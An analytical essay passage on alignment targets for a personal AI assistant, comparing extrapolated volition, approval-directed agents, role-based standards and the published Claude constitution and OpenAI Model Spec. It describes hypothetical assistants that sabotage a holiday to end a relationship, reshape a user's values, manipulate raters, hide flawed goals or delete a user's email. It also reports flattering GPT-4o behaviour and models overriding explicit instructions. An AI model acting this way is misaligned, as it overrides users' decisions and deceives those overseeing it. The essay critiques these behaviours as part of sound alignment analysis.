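People also disagree with themselves. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay by two alignment researchers, describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus a process that turns those goals into action. "What the person wants" could mean the goals of the parts or the result of the process.

In one of its examples, a man asks an AI to choose a nice place for a holiday with his partner. The AI simulates years of his inner dialogue and concludes that he stays in the relationship only because he is afraid of living alone, and that on longer reflection he would want to break up. So it books somewhere horrible, to start a quarrel that will end the relationship.

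One objection is that he would also be furious about the booking. A better forecast would include his wish that nobody manage his love life, and Yudkowsky does ask for people's volition to be extrapolated in the way they would want. The essay replies that a person's wishes about their own wishes can also conflict, so including them may only repeat the problem at a higher level. That is true in general, but it is a weak defence here because the AI has confused two forecasts. The man could conclude that he should leave his partner and still think that ruining the holiday was an outrageous way to help.

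Going by the person's overall request can fail in the opposite way. In another of the essay's examples, someone asks an AI to help them be more productive at work. They also care about friends, family, sport and art, which take up some of their attention. The AI could raise their productivity by making them care less about everything else. This would fulfil the request at the expense of things they value but weren't thinking about when they made it.

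Giving every part more time to think and letting the parts bargain may not be fairer. According to the essay, some values may be easier to compute than others and so gain influence as the AI reasons for longer. Ana's interest in a higher salary is easier to add up over twenty years than her attachment to her friends. A forecast based on extensive simulated reflection could favour the salary for that reason alone.

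### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed a middle course in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In his example, an AI called Arthur works for a man called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he had a few hours to think about it, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually rate the actions, so he doesn't need to be present.

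This is still a forecast, but it differs from an extrapolated volition in two ways. First, Hugh rates the action itself, including how Arthur goes about it, so the horrible holiday would score badly even if Hugh ought to leave his partner. Second, the forecast assumes a few hours of thought at a desk, which is close to real life. Christiano worries that the question "what would I say if I thought for a very long time?" could have a strange answer, because the thinking might change someone's priorities or convince them that they live in a simulation.

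He also expects the method to be more robust to mistakes. If Hugh is apathetic and rates things carelessly, Arthur becomes a lazy assistant, and Hugh will probably notice. An AI with slightly wrong long-term goals might have a reason to hide the problem from him.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much better or worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If he instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a fatal crossing −100, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour.

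Christiano thinks Hugh should want Arthur to consult him in person when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows the answer. Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly believes it knows. This is a better reason for asking than the one in the off-switch game, because it doesn't weaken as Arthur becomes more confident.

The main drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them. Arthur won't play a brilliant chess move if Hugh would think it foolish. Arthur might also find actions that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstood them. Christiano suggests that Arthur's reasoning should follow the same rule, so that it wouldn't look for such actions unless Hugh approved of the search. That would help prevent deliberate tricks, but Hugh could misjudge a step in the reasoning as easily as he misjudges an action.

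*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* defends the basic idea while rejecting the training methods Christiano hoped to use. An AI that aims for a good rating later has a reason to manipulate the person who gives it. If the AI instead evaluates each plan by the person's present standards, a plan to brainwash that person gets a low score, even if they would be pleased with it once brainwashed. The essay compares this to someone who takes pride in being honest because a person he admires values honesty. He wouldn't fake honesty to win that person's praise, because imagining how that person would react to the plan puts him off.

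According to the essay, two problems remain. Nobody can inspect the billions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned model of the person, and that model can be wrong. The person may also be unable to judge a plan that depends on ideas they don't understand. Ana can understand a lease, so the second problem hardly affects her. The first does affect her, because a model trained on her messages may predict how she writes about flats without predicting what would make her refuse one.

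### Reserve, sign or cancel

On Wednesday, the assistant finds a flat that Ana seems likely to want. It can reserve the flat with free cancellation, sign the lease, or cancel the search because it thinks she will decide to stay. The table uses the same gains and losses as before and assumes that the forecasting assistant has to settle the matter at once.

| How likely Ana is to be glad of the lease | Waits for Ana | Acts on its forecast | Acts on predicted approval |
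|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Reserves and tells her its doubts | Cancels the search | Asks whether to go on looking |
| 60% | Reserves | Cancels the search | Reserves |
| 95% | Reserves | Signs | Reserves, unless she has said it may sign |

The forecasting assistant's behaviour is most surprising at 60 per cent. It predicts that Ana will probably be glad of the lease, but it cancels the search because the possible loss is twice the possible gain. Ana would then find out that she had lost a flat she probably wanted. Letting the assistant reserve the flat would fix this, and would also follow Yudkowsky's rule about keeping options open.

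The assistant that acts on predicted approval usually reserves the flat too, because few people would approve of someone else signing a lease for them or ending their search without telling them. If Ana hates being asked and has told it to take anything suitable, it predicts that she would approve and signs. This spares her some questions that an assistant which always waited would ask, but it depends on the assistant having understood how much freedom she meant to give it.

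The reservation only postpones the choice until the following Wednesday. If Ana is on a plane then and the landlord won't extend the reservation, the assistant has to sign or let the flat go. At 60 per cent it should let it go. At 95 per cent its own calculations favour signing, but Ana would have to live with the lease if they were wrong. It would do better to ask her, when it makes the reservation, what to do if the reservation runs out while she can't be reached.

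## Can a standard of good assistance replace both targets?

A good human secretary would also ask Ana, before her flight, what to do if the reservation ran out. The secretary wouldn't need a theory of Ana's preferences to think of this, because it is part of doing the job well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a general-purpose AI assistant should likewise aim to meet the standard of a good assistant, and should treat the person's preferences as evidence of how to meet it.

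### Aligning an AI with a role

The view they oppose, which they call "preferentist", is that an AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as it can. They argue that in practice this view treats preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and other people. Ana's preferences are none of these things. They may change if she moves, and they leave her two jobs unranked. She wants blunt advice about a contract but gentle advice about leaving her friends. She may want to live near the centre mainly because her new colleagues do.

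The right replacement for preferences depends on how broad the AI's job is. A system with a narrow job can aim to meet the criteria for that job, as a route planner aims for quick, safe routes. An assistant that helps with almost anything has no single task that could set the criteria, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base them on its role instead. They present this as a research agenda and keep their arguments brief, so much of the detail is still missing.

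The earlier notation helps to show what would change. An intention-aligned AI chooses from S, the actions that fit what Ana has asked for and planned. Let N be the actions that a good assistant could properly take for her. Then, roughly,

role-aligned AI: choose from N, using what it knows of Ana's plans and of u.

Ana could claim a refund of 180 pounds from her old energy supplier. If people expect a good assistant to claim money that someone is plainly owed, and to report it the same day, the claim is in N even though Ana never asked for it. The assistant can then make the claim before the deadline. Hiding the best flats from her is not in N, even if the assistant believes that staying where she is would be worth 20,000 pounds to her. The standard therefore allows some unrequested help, but it does not allow an act just because the benefit is large.

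The same standard covers the situations that were difficult for the other two targets. When the assistant is unsure what Ana wants and the answer matters, it asks her. When she faces a hard choice, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the assistant to inform her decision without favouring either option.

If a person's values change, her assistant doesn't have to calculate how much her earlier and later selves should each count. Someone who has worked for her for ten years wouldn't hold her to what she wanted at the start, but would probably mention it if a new request contradicted something she had always cared about.

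The standard of good assistance is most useful when Ana wants to harm someone else. She planned to hide three extra tenants from her landlord, and neither her intentions nor her preferences gave the assistant a reason to refuse. The standard gives it one, because a good secretary doesn't deceive people on an employer's behalf.

But the standard comes from human assistants, who have human limits. A secretary forgets most of what an employer says, goes home at night, and usually can't change the employer's tastes by rearranging a list. An AI can search ten years of Ana's messages for signs of loneliness, and the existing norms for assistants don't cover how often it should. Somebody has to extend those norms to cases that no human assistant has faced.

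### What raters are judging

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that human ratings mostly teach an assistant the norms of its role, even though engineers call the ratings preferences. This is their answer to a developer who might object that training on people's preferences already produces useful assistants.

A rater who compares two replies to a stranger's question about divorce usually has no use for either reply herself, so she judges which is the better reply. A model trained on many such choices learns what raters think an assistant should do, but very little about what any one of them wants from life.

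If that is right, a developer who adopts the proposal can keep the same method but ask raters "Which reply would a good assistant give?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" The new question is better because it makes the standard explicit, so raters don't each have to guess what the developer means.

The argument is weaker when the person who rates the reply also asked the question. If Ana gives a thumbs-up to a message praising her choice of flat, she may only be reporting that she enjoyed reading it. OpenAI used such ratings in training the GPT-4o update that flattered people. Paid raters also have private tastes, such as a preference for long answers. So ratings reflect both a standard and private preferences, and how much of each depends on who rates the replies and what the developer asks them.

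### When the norms conflict

Wang objects that the norms of a role can also conflict, with no common measure for weighing them against each other. Suppose Ana has accepted the new job and told the assistant to stop raising doubts about it. The assistant then learns that her one old friend in the new city may be moving away. Candour is a reason to tell her, but respecting her instruction would mean saying nothing.

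The test that revealed a gap in Ana's preferences also works here. The assistant could improve the first option slightly by mentioning the news in one line instead of a paragraph. If the shorter version still isn't clearly better than silence, the two options weren't equal to begin with, and the standard has a gap too.

Wang describes two ways AI agents usually handle several objectives. One is to add up their weighted scores. Suppose telling Ana scores 9 for candour and 3 for respect, while silence scores 2 for candour and 9 for respect.

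| Weight on candour | Weight on respect | Telling her | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 |

A small change in the weights reverses the answer, so whoever sets them decides the case. Engineers already set weights like these for driverless cars, whose planning software combines safety, comfort, progress and other goals into a single score. Wang points out that engineers tune the weights in test scenarios and that nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement.

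The other method, Pareto optimisation, discards any option if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. It would keep both telling Ana and staying silent, which seems right. But it would also keep both if the news were a gas leak in her flat, because silence would still spare her an interruption. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where each option is better in some respect but nobody finds the choice hard. An assistant that used only this method couldn't distinguish a real conflict between norms from an easy case.

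Recognising a hard choice wouldn't be enough to resolve it. People can often resolve one by deliberating, but Wang thinks current AI agents can only pick arbitrarily, because they can't revise their own objectives for a reason. The assistant can hand the choice between Ana's two jobs back to her, but it can't easily do the same with a conflict between its own norms. For example, if it asks whether she wants to hear something she told it not to mention, it has already partly broken her instruction.

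Wang's objection is sound, but it still leaves the proposal better off than preference matching. The assistant's norms concern how to help Ana, so a gap in them usually matters less than a gap in her view of how to live. People can also discuss a difficult case before it arises and agree on a rule. This wouldn't close every gap, but Ana could settle one of the worst by telling the assistant at the outset to always pass on serious news, even if she later asks it to stop raising doubts.

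### Who writes the standard?

Ana's preferences are her own, but a standard of good assistance may come from someone else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected by a standard to negotiate and agree on it. In practice, developers write their own. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes its Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to stay within them. Other companies can direct the models within those boundaries, and users can direct them within whatever room those companies leave.

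This objection matters less for rules that protect other people. A client doesn't write the professional rules that bind her solicitor, and letting her do so would be a bad idea, since some of them protect others from clients. The objection has more force when a rule concerns only Ana, such as how often the assistant should raise her health. If the developer's idea of good help overrides hers there, the assistant serves the developer's idea of how she should live.

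A developer can meet part of this objection by letting users change such rules. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes how OpenAI does this. Only the Model Spec itself can contain "root-level" rules, which nobody using the model can change. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and context can implicitly override weaker guidelines. The latest version moves the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets that change, but it gives Ana more say over how her assistant works.

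The objection also applies to preference alignment, since a developer still has to choose which of Ana's actions count as evidence of her preferences, and she will probably never see that choice. She can, however, read a published standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up copyright in their documents, so anyone can adapt them, although Ana can't retrain a model to follow her version.

### Two published standards

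Anthropic's current constitution for its Claude models is dated 21 January 2026. Askell and colleagues describe it as the final authority on Claude's character, though some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

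Both companies rely on the idea of a role. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) compared its models to a human assistant of high integrity. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude ask what a conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a human. That adjustment is an attempt to solve the problem of extending human norms to an AI.

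Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The table compares the two documents' guidance for a model helping one person.

| Consideration | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | What kind of target it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal request | Read it neither too literally nor too liberally | Follow the letter and the spirit | An instruction, used as evidence of an intention |
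| Deeper goal | Attend to the goal behind the request | Help people pursue what matters to them, and check before taking up a new opportunity | An intention if the person has a plan, otherwise a preference |
| Unstated standards | Meet standards the person wouldn't think to mention | Use context and follow relevant social norms | Partly a preference, partly a norm of the role |
| Right to decide | Voice concerns, then respect the decision | Warn, then let the person decide | Deference |
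| Long-term well-being | Give it weight alongside immediate interests | Raise overlooked consequences and likely regrets | The person's interests, or a forecast of later judgement |
| Reliance | Accept reliance the person would endorse on reflection | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Idealised judgement in the constitution, a general aim in the Spec |

Neither company has chosen a single target. Their documents differ from pure intention alignment or pure preference alignment mostly in what the model should do when the rows conflict.

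OpenAI's clearest rule is that a preference the model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. The model also should not treat a single request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is. Suppose Ana once asked for ground-floor flats because she had sprained her ankle. An assistant that followed these rules wouldn't keep filtering out upper floors a year later, and if she asked for a top-floor flat, it would look for one whatever her past choices suggested.

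The rules on context also cover standards that Ana might not think to state. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. In another, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Similarly, Ana's assistant should not tell a landlord that she may not take the job. When it uses what it knows about her, it must answer questions about that use fully and correctly, so she could find out why it keeps showing her the river.

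Both companies reject a literal reading of requests, but they limit how far a model can depart from them. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can suggest a safer route to the person's goal, but it shouldn't do something else unless they ask it to. In Ana's case, a season ticket from the outlying town would cancel out the savings on rent, so Claude should show her the figures and leave the search as she set it.

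The Spec gives its most careful treatment to conflicts between present intentions and later judgement. The passage Mowshowitz quotes starts from two failures. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims at immediate approval, is least useful in the cases its users didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its judgement in place of theirs. OpenAI therefore lets the model consider how the person would respond given more information or time, and raise this with them, but the model must not treat its forecast as "a decision the user has already made".

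One of OpenAI's examples is a user who might regret sending an angry email. Suppose Ana writes one to her landlord at midnight and tells the assistant to send it. The assistant is 90 per cent sure that she will regret it by morning. An AI that aimed at her later judgement would delete the email. Under the Spec, GPT can point out that she may regret sending it, but sends it if she still wants to. If GPT were more confident, its warning would be more useful, but the decision would still be hers.

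OpenAI wants the model to check with the person when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection, but Ana can't answer if she goes to bed straight after giving the instruction. The assistant must then either hold the email until morning, which overrules her for eight hours, or send it without her answer, which makes the check pointless. Holding it seems better here because she can still send it tomorrow, but sending it would be better if it had to reach the landlord by midnight.

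Anthropic leaves more of these conflicts to Claude's judgement but gives some direction. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favour their right to decide over their welfare. This conflicts with aiming at the person's interests, and usually with aiming at their informed preferences too.

The constitution comes closest to making idealised judgement the target in its treatment of reliance. People can rely on Claude for things they don't want to do themselves, such as writing code, if they would endorse this on reflection. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, but should also help them find other sources. This standard has the same difficulties as idealised judgement, because Claude has to estimate what a person would endorse. The estimate is easier when the person has said what they want. If Ana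 has told the assistant that she wants to get better at negotiating, it has good evidence that she wouldn't endorse letting it write every message to her landlord.

Mowshowitz, who thinks well of the Spec overall, criticises many of its new examples because their answers are too obvious to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. For instance, few people would defend telling a woman's colleagues that she is pregnant. An example in which two of the company's five values conflicted would better show how to rank them, and would address Wang's objection directly. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed instructions to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. A model may need more of a character to fill gaps in its rules.

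### Do models follow these standards?

OpenAI concedes that its models in use do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues concede that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. Experiments on how models help one person give some idea of how far models fall short of these documents, although most tested models older than the current documents, and none tested a whole document.

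The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang is relevant to OpenAI's rule about inferred preferences. When a person's instructions and past choices conflicted, GPT-5.4 followed the instructions only about half the time. A model that always put explicit instructions first would score far higher, though perhaps not 100 per cent, because the instructions were brief and some may have left room for the past choices to decide the answer.

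Models do even worse at checking for unstated standards. When a request omitted a constraint, the agents that Huang and colleagues tested asked for clarification in fewer than one in twenty attempts. The test was artificial because no user would have answered, but a conscientious professional would ask about access to secret files more often than that.

The two companies describe the assistant's role in similar terms, but GPT-5.2 asked questions in more than twice as many sessions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same office tasks. A test like this would be a better guide than either company's document to how often Ana's assistant will interrupt her with questions.

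The evidence on well-being and reliance is harder to turn into a score. Severe problems were rare in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. But some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, so their reliance failed the test that Anthropic's constitution now sets, which is whether users would endorse it on reflection. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so a developer who trained on those ratings would be working against its own standard.

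### Representing values directly

A rival proposal is to improve the AI's understanding of the person rather than have it aim at the standards of a role. It starts from a criticism that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also make, that a preference ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Many of those reasons involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "welcoming" or "exploitative", which describe something and judge it at the same time.

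*Full-Stack Alignment*, a December 2025 paper that Zhi-Xuan co-wrote, calls for "thick models of value". These would give a person's values an explicit structure, so that an AI could tell an enduring value from a passing want and apply the value in new situations. The paper is mostly about aligning AI and institutions together, but the idea also applies to one person. The paper criticizes utility functions, preference rankings and unstructured text. The last criticism would apply to much of what developers write in documents like the constitution and the Spec.

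For example, Ana may like her current street because friends drop by unannounced. An assistant that recorded only her choices might look for a street with similar trees and rents. One that understood what she valued would look for somewhere close to people she is likely to befriend, even if the street looked nothing like her current one. It might also notice that her new wish for a river view was unconnected to anything else she cared about and had appeared after a month of seeing riverside listings. That would be a good reason to ask her about the wish, though it wouldn't prove that the assistant had caused it.

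A person's values are hard to identify. If the assistant asks Ana, she may give the reasons she would like to have. If it infers her values from her behaviour, it faces the same ambiguity as any other method that learns from behaviour. Somebody also has to decide what counts as an enduring value. Ana's wish to earn more could be a passing want or part of a long-held commitment to supporting her mother.

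A better model of her values wouldn't determine which job she should choose either. She values both her career and her friends, and describing each more fully doesn't rank them. Even if the assistant understood both perfectly, it would still need a rule about whether to speak up when she was about to neglect one.
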